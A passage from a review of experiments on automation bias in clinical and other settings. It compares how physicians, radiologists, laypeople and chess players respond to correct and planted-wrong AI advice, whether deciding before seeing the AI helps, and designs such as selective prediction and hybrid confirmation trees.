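Researchers have run similar experiments with clinicians for decades. Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical evidence in 2012, as did Lyell and Coiera in 2017. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* draws on this literature and reports that heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure all make automation bias more likely. Lyell and Coiera focused on how hard the advice is to verify. As *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises it, users defer more when an output is harder to corroborate. In the life-support experiments, which fit this pattern, students completed 98% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91% for the most complicated.

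Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These falls compare results with correct suggestions to results with wrong ones, so they do not measure the difference between having an AI and having none. Correct suggestions probably raised the first figure in each pair, and the cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects physicians' diagnoses, treats the experiment as one of several small or non-randomised studies that cannot establish how large the harm is.

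Jabbour and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised study with written cases at several centres. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports as the main result that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Systematic bias is a particular danger in an AI that checks decisions, because the AI makes the same mistake about every patient of a certain kind, and a clinician who sees only a few such patients may never notice the pattern.

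Training in the use of AI does not reliably stop people from following its wrong advice. Sánchez describes a randomised trial from 2025 in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had already been trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites what appears to be the same trial as evidence that a state-of-the-art model can shape a practitioner's judgement even when the model is wrong. Similarly, students in Skitka's experiment still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives after learning about automation bias.

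A pilot study suggests that distrusting a particular piece of advice is not enough either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short patient descriptions, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and won or lost points accordingly.

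Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. On average, they rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale, so they had some sense that these were worse. They made the right decision 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything. These figures are approximate because the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Nobody diagnosed the patients without AI, so some participants may have accepted a wrong diagnosis that they would have reached on their own.

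### Physicians who could see the results

In all of the experiments above, the individual case contained the evidence against the automation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an error that was visible only over a series of patients. They recruited 105 physicians for one experiment and 118 for another through an online survey platform, and asked them to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had labelled each of 60 fictitious patients as highly or slightly sensitive to the drug. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

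In both experiments, patients recovered at the same rates whatever their label. In the first, 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the correct rating to be the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

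| | Drug works | Drug is useless |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Slightly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for the "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for the "slightly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a working drug from nearly half of the patients with the AI's less favourable label. In both experiments, they rated the drug about 20 points higher for patients with the more favourable label. Physicians in the first experiment who thought the AI more reliable did not follow its labels significantly more.

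Following the labels also limited what the physicians could learn. The average physician in the first experiment treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only about three untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. A doctor who follows an AI's advice in nearly every case may never produce the evidence that would show the advice is wrong. This cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the physicians could also have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered equally often.

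The experiments had no group without labels, so they cannot show how much of the misplaced faith in the useless drug the AI caused. Vinas and colleagues chose the high recovery rate because earlier research had shown that people readily credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The AI cannot easily explain why physicians gave the drug 47 out of 100 for patients it had labelled poor candidates. The 20-point gap between the groups is better evidence of the AI's influence, since the labels were the only difference between them. But a human expert's labels might have had the same effect. An earlier study by the same team found a similar pattern among anonymous internet users without presenting the labels as an AI's work.

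Vinas and colleagues also discuss a more charitable reading. Physicians learn to work within established classifications and to depart from them only for a strong reason. Nobody told these physicians whether the AI had been tested, and one who assumed it was based on data from thousands of patients could reasonably have given little weight to 60 outcomes. Vinas and colleagues reply that the physicians' ratings of the drug, at least, should have followed the recoveries they had seen. This reply is persuasive for the useless drug, but less so for the gap between the groups, because a physician who trusted the classification would expect such a gap.

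### Experiments in which people resisted

Other professionals have followed wrong advice much less often. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their choice. The AI recommended dangerously high or low doses for two of the six patients.

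When asked whether they would stop the AI from giving its recommended dose automatically, the physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 83% rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. The paper's summary compares the 92% with the 29%, but the 29% does not include such requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison. In some of the unsafe cases, the nurse, who followed a script, then tried to talk the physicians out of their decision and succeeded 5% of the time.

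The physicians had reason to be careful. They knew that nobody had tested the AI on current patients, they had no time pressure, and the unsafe doses were extreme. Eye tracking of 19 of them showed that they looked more at the AI's display when its advice was unsafe, but no more at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised the dose as wrong from what they already knew about the patient. They might not have recognised a subtler error this way.

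Festor and colleagues also calculated how far each physician moved from the original dose towards the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. A physician can refuse to let the AI give a dose and still shift their own dose towards the one it recommended. An experiment that records only whether people accept or reject the advice would miss this influence.

The main danger in the ward was that physicians failed to stop bad advice, but in an experiment with dermatologists it was that they failed to use good advice. Küper (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reports this online experiment, in which 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions, saw an AI's classification, and could then change their answer. The AI improved their accuracy by only one percentage point.

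The dermatologists gained much less from the AI's answers than they could have. In 1,384 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of them (10%). In another 569 cases, the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, and the dermatologist gave up the right answer in 82 (14%). The net gain from switching was 57 correct answers. If the dermatologists had adopted the AI's answer in all of these cases, the net gain would have been 815.

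By these counts, the dermatologists were no more likely to accept correct objections than wrong ones. They still benefited slightly because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. Küper does report that they relied on the AI a little more when its advice was correct, but the difference was very small. A researcher who planted only wrong advice would have seen these dermatologists resist 86% of it and concluded that they handled AI well, without seeing that they resisted correct advice even more often.

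Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in public administration with three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with civil servants. They compared advice from an algorithm with equivalent advice from a human expert, and people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. This differs from the trust game described earlier, in which the AI label made advice more influential. The civil servants took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that Dutch authorities had used in childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. The comparison also addresses a narrower question than the medical experiments do, because people who follow an algorithm and a human expert equally often may still follow both too often.

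### Whether expertise protects

In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, while the very experienced were 37 points less accurate. But even the very experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

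Dermatologists with more experience relied slightly less on the AI, which is not in itself a sign of skill. In the intensive-care simulation, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and junior physicians stopped 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The juniors asked for a second opinion far more often, in 70% of cases compared with 28% for the seniors. Including these requests, the juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and the seniors 91%. A junior doctor who knows when to ask for help may be as safe as a senior doctor who decides alone, if someone is available to ask.

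Expertise seems to protect people mainly when it lets them work out the answer for themselves. A radiologist can check the AI's suggestion against their own reading of the mammogram. The physicians in the study by Vinas and colleagues faced an invented disease and an invented drug, so their medical knowledge was of little use, and they behaved much like the internet users before them. An experienced doctor may have a similar problem with a rare disease or a new treatment, and those are also the cases where a hospital might most want a second opinion from an AI.

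### How often it would happen in practice

These experiments cannot show how often AI causes professionals to make mistakes at work, because the experimenters chose how often the aid would be wrong, and their choices differed widely.

| Experiment | Participants | Advice that was wrong | Response to the wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, simulated cockpit | Students | About 6% of directives | Followed 65% |
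| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Engineering students | 1 diagnosis in 19 | 43% of participants accepted it |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Nurses and physicians | 52% of recommendations | Accepted 50% |
| Festor and colleagues | Intensive-care physicians | 33% of recommendations | Did not stop 17% |

The rates in the last column also depend on the task and on what counts as following the advice. They can differ widely even for the same task. Manzey and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with the life-support simulation, one in which 21% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis and another in which 75% did.

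The harm from a real AI depends on how often it is wrong and how often people accept its wrong advice. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, the AI raised 45 false objections. If doctors accept 14% of these, as the dermatologists did, they make about 6 new errors. If they accept half, as the nurses and physicians did with wrong recommendations, they make about 22. At the same acceptance rates, an AI that disputed 1% of the right decisions instead of 5% would cause between 1 and 5 new errors. Experiments with planted errors can measure the acceptance rate, but measuring the rate of false objections requires testing the AI itself.

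Planted errors also tend to occur in different cases from real ones. The unaided students in the cockpit experiment handled nearly all of the 12 events on which the aid failed, and 13 of the 14 unaided students in the life-support experiment identified the critical fault. This makes the aid's effect easy to isolate, because almost every error in the aided group is due to the aid. But if a real AI errs on the same cases as the doctor, the doctor might have made the same mistake alone, so the AI would cause fewer additional errors than the experiments suggest.

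The largest gap for AI validation is false confirmations, where the AI agrees with a person's mistake. The experiments mostly measure what happens when an aid contradicts the right answer or gives a wrong one before the person has decided. Even the two that recorded a first judgement, with the dermatologists and the intensive-care physicians, report mainly on disagreement. A doctor who has missed a clot and then sees the AI agree has no conflict to resolve. To measure the effect of that agreement, an experiment would have to let participants make their own mistakes, have the AI confirm some and not comment on others, and then compare how often participants found the error in each case.

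Simulations and written cases could overestimate or underestimate automation bias. No patient is at risk, so participants may take less care than they would at work. But they also know that researchers are studying them and may suspect a trick, which would make them more careful. A written case usually puts all the relevant facts on one page, whereas a doctor on a busy shift has to find them in the record. In an experiment, a wrong recommendation comes within an hour or two of the first correct one, but in a hospital it might come after months in which the AI had given the doctor no reason to doubt it.

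## Experiments on whether the person or the AI judges first

In most of the experiments with planted errors, people saw the automation's answer before reaching their own. A common proposal is to have the person decide first, so that the AI's answer cannot anchor their initial judgment. A doctor who decides first also has to search the record without a suggested answer, which gives her a better chance of reading the nurse's note about the long flight. If the AI later objects to a correct diagnosis, she already knows some of the evidence against the objection.

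But people may defend an answer once they have recorded it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews psychological research on why people resist revising a decision. Reopening a finished analysis takes effort, and people tend to favour evidence for a choice they have already made. In one study the paper cites, people felt more regret after reversing a decision, even though reversals tended to improve the outcome. Deciding first could therefore reduce commission errors but increase under-reliance. Earlier experiments with laypeople had not settled which effect is larger. Of three that the paper describes, one found slightly better predictions when people decided first, one found less reliance on wrong advice, and one found no difference.

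### Physicians and a diagnostic AI

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders, physician first and AI first, with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they named three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to make its own analysis of the case, compare it with the physician's and comment on both.

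Twenty-seven physicians used the AI from the start. The other 43 first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written. Physicians graded all the answers without knowing where each one came from.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary resources | 75% |
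| Physicians who decided first, after seeing the AI's response | 82% |
| Physicians who had the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of starting with the AI. Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one that would still matter to patients.

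The group that started with the AI scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that a physician would act on. This difference was significant, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16 points, but the evidence for it is weaker than that suggests. Everett and colleagues had listed this score as one of four secondary outcomes, and their test treated every case as a separate observation, although each physician contributed three or four. If some physicians are better than others, such a test makes the result look more certain than it is.

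The physicians who decided first were willing to change their answers. After they saw the AI's response, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, by a single point in 11 of those 12. They may have been at a disadvantage because the AI had read their answers and tended to repeat them. The two groups in the trial therefore differed in the advice they received as well as in the order.

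Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025), in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found that physicians diagnosed most accurately when they saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis. They were less accurate when the advice appeared alongside the clinical information, and least accurate without any advice. Their confidence also matched their accuracy best when the advice came after the initial diagnosis, less well when it came with the clinical information, and worst without any advice.

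The physicians thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could follow how they reached each diagnosis. Those who decided first reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly and engaged more with the AI's reasoning. They were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and they gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. In this experiment, recording an answer did not make the physicians defensive. However, explaining their reasoning to a researcher may encourage doctors to reconsider, and they do not usually have to do this on a ward.

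### Radiologists who seldom revised

Participants in a study by Fogliato and colleagues were much more reluctant to revise their answers. The study asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays of 40 dogs and mark which of 33 possible findings were present in each. An AI gave its confidence in every finding and displayed a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or higher. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers.

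The eight radiologists who decided first changed 70 of their 10,560 answers. When their answer differed from the AI's, they revised it about 5% of the time. The AI was right on 94% of the findings, the radiologists who saw its advice first on 91%, and those who decided first on 90%. These figures are a poor measure of how well anyone detected disease, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who marked nothing would have been right on 93%.

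The red triangles show the AI's influence more clearly. A finding that the AI rates at 61% is hardly more likely to be present than one it rates at 59%, but only the first has a triangle. The advice-first radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for the decide-first radiologists. Since the decide-first group made so few revisions, most of their 15-point rise probably reflects differences between the findings. The additional 13 points in the advice-first group are therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 28.

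This influence was much weaker for critical findings, where a mistake would be most serious. Among flagged findings that did not need urgent care, the advice-first radiologists marked 76% as present and the decide-first radiologists 65%. Among critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. This may be because radiologists look harder for something life-threatening and so depend less on a flag.

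Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, although Fogliato and colleagues had expected deciding first to take longer. Radiologists who decided first rated the AI as less useful, and they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. This combination is worrying for AI validation, because an AI's objection is useful only if it changes the decision or prompts a second opinion.

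### Laypeople who became less certain

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, ran two experiments on criminal cases. In the first, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability that each was guilty as high, medium or low. They also saw assessments, supposedly from an AI, that fitted the statements about the first two defendants and contradicted those about the third.

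Of the participants who judged the third defendant before seeing the AI's wrong assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged after seeing it. But judging first did little to improve the final decisions, in which participants could confirm or modify the AI's assessment. In those decisions, 43% of the participants who had judged first were right, compared with 34% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

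Among the 74 people who judged first, the number with the right answer fell from 49 to 32 after the AI's false objection. Of those who ended up with a wrong answer, only 10 agreed with the AI and the others chose "medium", so counting only complete reversals would have missed most of the drop in accuracy.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, with the AI wrong in three. The statements pointed more clearly to guilt or innocence, and participants rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100. When the statements indicated innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had. Yet after seeing the wrong assessments, only 31% of the decide-first group and 30% of the advice-first group answered all three of those cases correctly.

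### Why the results differ

The results may conflict partly because the experiments differed in how much better the AI was than the people it advised. Seeing the AI's answer first makes people more likely to adopt it, whether it is right or wrong, which helps if the AI is usually right. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to agree most, the group that saw the AI's answer first was 2 points more accurate than the group that decided first when the AI was right, and 4 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, showing the AI's answer first improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This threshold is rough because it rests on small differences between small groups.

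This explanation fits the trial by Everett and colleagues, where the AI outscored unaided physicians by 12 points and the group that saw it first did at least as well. It also fits the harm Agudo and colleagues found when they looked separately at cases where the AI was wrong. It does not fit the think-aloud experiment. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that deciding first made physicians better at distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice. If the order changed only how readily people followed the AI, deciding first would have made them reject more of both.

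What the AI showed people could partly explain this. The veterinary radiologists saw a percentage and a triangle, with no reasoning to examine, and they had 33 answers per image to reconsider. The physicians in the think-aloud experiment and in the trial by Everett and colleagues could examine the AI's reasoning, and both groups revised many of their answers. Deciding first may be useful only when people also have a reason to doubt their initial judgement.

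The effect of deciding first may also depend on the difficulty of the case. In an experiment described in *The Devil's Advocate*, 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Deciding first helped them on cases of medium difficulty but could reduce their accuracy on difficult ones. *The Devil's Advocate* attributes this to experts resisting when they are contradicted after deciding, because the contradiction threatens their professional identity. A simpler possible explanation is that first answers are wrong more often on difficult cases, so the same reluctance to revise them does more harm.

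Chance could also explain some of the disagreement, since one study had only eight radiologists in its decide-first group. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give the same advice in both orders and vary how accurate the AI is, how hard the cases are and whether the AI gives its reasons.

### Measuring influence from a first and a final answer

Having the person decide first makes the AI's influence easier to measure, even where it does not improve decisions. If a hospital knows only that its doctors and its AI agreed, it cannot tell whether the AI changed anyone's mind. In the earlier example of 1,000 decisions, a doctor who never looked at the AI's response would still agree with it 875 times.

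Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, define an AI's influence as its capacity to change a person's decision, or their confidence in it. They propose measures built from three pieces of information, namely the person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision. When a decision has only two possible answers, the cases that matter most are these:

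| First decision | AI's advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepted a true objection |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected a true objection |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rejected a false objection |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The person accepted a false objection |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A false confirmation left the error in place |

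Two measures in their framework summarise how people handle disagreement:

Relative AI reliance = true objections accepted / all true objections

Relative self-reliance = false objections rejected / all false objections

Relative AI reliance is a1 in the earlier formulas, and relative self-reliance is 1 − a0. A person who handled every objection correctly would score 1 on both. The dermatologists in the online experiment described earlier score 0.10 on the first and 0.86 on the second.

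Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed on as many as 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on decision quality varied widely. It influenced X-ray readings the most. On MRI scans, clinicians who were wrong when the AI was right kept their answers more often than they changed them. Their score on a measure of self-anchoring was 6.94, and any score above 1 indicates this tendency. The counts given earlier for spinal X-rays and knee MRI show the same contrast.

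People sometimes correct their own mistakes between the first and final answers just by looking again, and all these measures would count those corrections as effects of the AI. To allow for that, an experiment needs a group that answers twice without any advice.

### When the AI responds to a first decision

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested how people respond to an AI that performs badly. They gave 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers three X-ray examinations each, drawn at random from a set of 21 of the arm and hand. The radiographers first judged whether each image showed a problem such as a fracture. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most affected the AI's output, followed by its diagnosis and percentage confidence, and could change their minds at each stage.

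The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Twelve of the 21 were normal, so calling every examination normal would have scored the same. Even so, correct feedback raised participants' accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by only 4.8 points. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, which fits the mammography experiment, in which wrong suggestions affected the least experienced radiologists most.

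The participants' trust in the AI declined over the session, although nobody told them which answers were correct. They seem to have noticed that its advice was poor. A doctor checking an AI that is right 95% of the time would have far fewer chances to notice its mistakes.

In the tumour-cell experiment described earlier, wrong AI advice overturned a better judgement in 7% of the estimates. The experts had made their unaided estimates two weeks before the AI-assisted ones (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026, *Stuck on Suggestions*). Because they had no fresh answer of their own to look back at, the experiment tests how far advice moves people from what they would otherwise say, rather than whether they defend a decision they have just made.

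The gap also means that some of the 7% may be ordinary inconsistency. Pathologists often disagree about the percentage of tumour cells, and the same person may give a different figure on another day. Nobody repeated the task without AI, so the experiment cannot show how many estimates would have worsened anyway. There is stronger evidence that the AI had some influence. When Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted average, the AI's figure had nearly as much weight as the expert's own earlier estimate.

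The pathology experts worked against a timer on half of the images. Under time pressure, they did not abandon a better judgement for wrong advice more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. They also gave the AI's figure more weight. These results are compatible because a hurried expert making a numerical estimate can move further towards a wrong figure without doing so more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident in their unaided estimates.

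### False confirmation

False confirmation is harder to measure than the effect of an objection, because a wrong decision that stays the same leaves no visible trace. The usual measure for numerical judgements makes the difficulty plain:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor estimates the chance of a clot at 10%, the AI estimates 50%, and she revises her estimate to 22%, she has moved 12 of the 40 points towards the AI, which means she gave its advice a weight of 0.3. That is about the average weight people give to advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite. But if the AI also estimates 10%, there is no gap to divide by, so the weight is undefined even if the AI's agreement is why she stops looking.

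Rosbach and colleagues therefore took a different approach in their separate analysis of false confirmation, which used the same two-stage task. They found that experts who had made a mistaken estimate were more likely to end up in line with the AI when its figure was close to their own. Part of this association would appear even if the AI had no influence, because an expert who barely changed their estimate would still land near an AI figure that was close to it from the start. It is harder to explain in the same way why the experts were more confident in their assessments when the AI's output matched their earlier judgement. The AI's agreement seems to have reassured them.

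Under time pressure, the experts relied on the AI more overall, but its agreement with their own view had less effect on whether they accepted its figure. Rosbach and colleagues had expected agreement to matter more, on the theory that people in a hurry fall back on what they already believe. Agreement may have mattered less because the experts relied on the AI under time pressure whether or not it matched their view. The reduction in this bias is not evidence that time pressure makes an AI check safer, because the experts also depended more on the AI's figure, including when it was wrong.

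In the study of ear infections mentioned earlier, two-thirds of all errors were wrong diagnoses that the AI had confirmed, which suggests how much false confirmation could matter. The physicians had made these mistakes before they saw the AI's advice, so the figure does not show that the AI caused them, but an objection from the AI might have prevented them.

Campagner and colleagues' definition of influence can cover this case if researchers record confidence as well as decisions. A doctor who becomes more confident in a wrong diagnosis after the AI confirms it has been influenced, even though her diagnosis has not changed. That confidence could lead her to cancel a test or send the patient home sooner. An experiment that ends at the diagnosis would miss those effects.

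### Keeping the two judgements apart

Agudo and colleagues conclude that the person should judge first, the AI should give a second opinion, and somebody else should settle any disagreement. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar arrangement, the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case, also without seeing the AI's answer.

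For a decision with two possible answers, the result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, except that the second person has to work only when the first two votes are split. If p is the accuracy of each person, q is the accuracy of the AI, and all their errors are independent, then

Accuracy of the tree = pq + p²(1 − q) + pq(1 − p)

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If doctors are right 90% of the time and the AI is right 93.5% of the time, as in the earlier example, the tree would be right 97.8% of the time and make 22 errors in 1,000 decisions.

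Real judges share many errors, so Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy, detecting deepfakes and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. They simulated the tree using the unaided answers of every possible pair of people on each case. They then compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves.

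The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. Its advantage came from how it settled disagreements.

| | People who received the AI's advice | Second person in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Sided with the AI when it was right | 34% | 71% |
| Sided against the AI when it was wrong | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed an opinion usually kept it, which protected them from bad advice but wasted much of the good advice. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that radiologists gave an AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The second person in the tree had no earlier answer to defend, but that probably does not fully explain the difference, because someone who has misread a case may misread it again for the same reason, while a newcomer may read it correctly.

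The tree did 11.9 points worse than ordinary advice when the AI was wrong and 10.4 points better when the AI was right. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage if the AI were right in fewer than about 53% of cases. The tree also depends on people being competent at the task. In some comparisons where the AI explained its answers, people with advice beat the tree, but only at spotting fake hotel reviews, a task on which unaided people were right 51% of the time.

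Applying the rates in the table to the earlier 1,000 decisions gives a rough estimate of the benefit. The AI confirms 20 wrong decisions and raises 80 true objections and 45 false ones. Doctors who responded to its advice like the people in these datasets would end with about 82 errors, and the tree would end with about 67. Both totals are far higher than the 22 errors predicted by the formula. People who broke ties in the datasets were right much less than 90% of the time, partly because disagreements tend to arise on hard cases and partly because many participants were less skilled than the doctors in the example.

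This analysis did not test the tree in real work. A doctor who knows she is seeing a case only because a colleague and an AI disagreed might be more careful than usual, or might guess which of them had said what. The tree also had a second person's help on between 22% and 49% of cases, while the people with AI advice worked alone, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgements separate.

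Berger and colleagues suggest giving the tie-breaking role to senior staff, who would see only a minority of cases. The results support this because a strong second judge raised accuracy considerably, while a weak one could make the tree worse than ordinary advice. But even the best second judge never sees cases where the first doctor and the AI make the same mistake. In the example, the 20 false confirmations would go unexamined, and a hospital could find such errors only if it also sent some of the agreements to a second doctor.

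## Experiments on how often the AI speaks and what it shows

If a hospital accepts decisions without further review when the doctor and the AI agree, it still has to choose whether to show the doctor those agreements (active support) or only the AI's objections (passive support). If the AI is silent only when it agrees, its silence gives the doctor the same information as a confirmation. But an AI can also be silent because it is unsure or has stopped receiving blood results, and the doctor may not know why.

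### Withholding unreliable predictions

In selective prediction, an AI shows most of its predictions but withholds those that seem likely to mislead. Developers have mostly tested this in simulations, which assume that people who get no prediction decide as they would without any AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 259 professionals, most of them hospital physicians and the rest mainly nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

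Each clinician treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, the first three without AI and the other six with it. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment, and a patient could have several of them or none. One group saw the AI's prediction for every condition. For some conditions, the other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of a prediction. The researchers knew the diagnoses, so they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld some correct ones, which made up 11% of all withheld predictions.

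| Conditions with an unreliable prediction | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Absent conditions that clinicians treated | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Present conditions that clinicians left untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Each row comes from a separate statistical model, so the rows do not add up exactly. Withholding the predictions brought overtreatment back to its original level, but clinicians still left as many conditions untreated as when they saw the wrong predictions. For these patients, undertreatment may be the more harmful error.

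Before using the AI, clinicians in the selective group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the condition was present. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians nevertheless took it to mean that the condition was absent, and that the predictions still on the screen came to mind more easily. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may treat only the heart failure. The experiment did not test either explanation.

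Undertreatment rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work, but by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may teach people what a deferral means. However, the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference statistically. The cases without AI always came first, so clinicians may also have hurried through the later cases and selected fewer treatments, which could explain part of the rise. A group that treated all nine patients without AI would have shown whether this happened.

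Outside an experiment, nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong, so the AI has to withhold its least certain ones. Suppose the AI in the earlier example of 1,000 decisions withholds its 50 least certain objections, of which 20 are true and 30 false. It now raises 15 false objections instead of 45, but 40 of the 925 decisions it doesn't object to (4.3%) are wrong, which is twice as many unchallenged mistakes as before. A doctor who accepts every objection would make fewer errors overall, 55 instead of 65, but more of them would be missed problems. Selective prediction can therefore protect people from wrong output only by also withholding some right output, and the experiment kept that loss artificially low.

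### A flag or a recommended move

An AI that gives passive support can display an answer when it finds a problem, or just prompt the person to look again. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, summarising their 2025 study, describe testing these designs on about 300 chess players from 55 countries. The players ranged from amateurs to elite professionals, and 36 held master titles. They played full games with no AI, with an "attention signal" that marked a position as critical, or with an "action signal" that also revealed the best move.

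Both signals improved play. The recommended move helped more at the moment it appeared, but players made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. After an attention signal, they thought more carefully and also played better on later moves. Poulidis and colleagues conclude that a recommended move interrupts a player's thinking and leaves them less prepared for later moves.

Another possible reason is that a strong model rates actions assuming the best follow-up, which a person may fail to find, as Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*. A chess player who plays an AI's brilliant sacrifice without seeing its purpose could end up worse off than after a modest move of their own. Similarly, a doctor who starts a treatment because an AI recommended it may not know what to do when the patient reacts badly.

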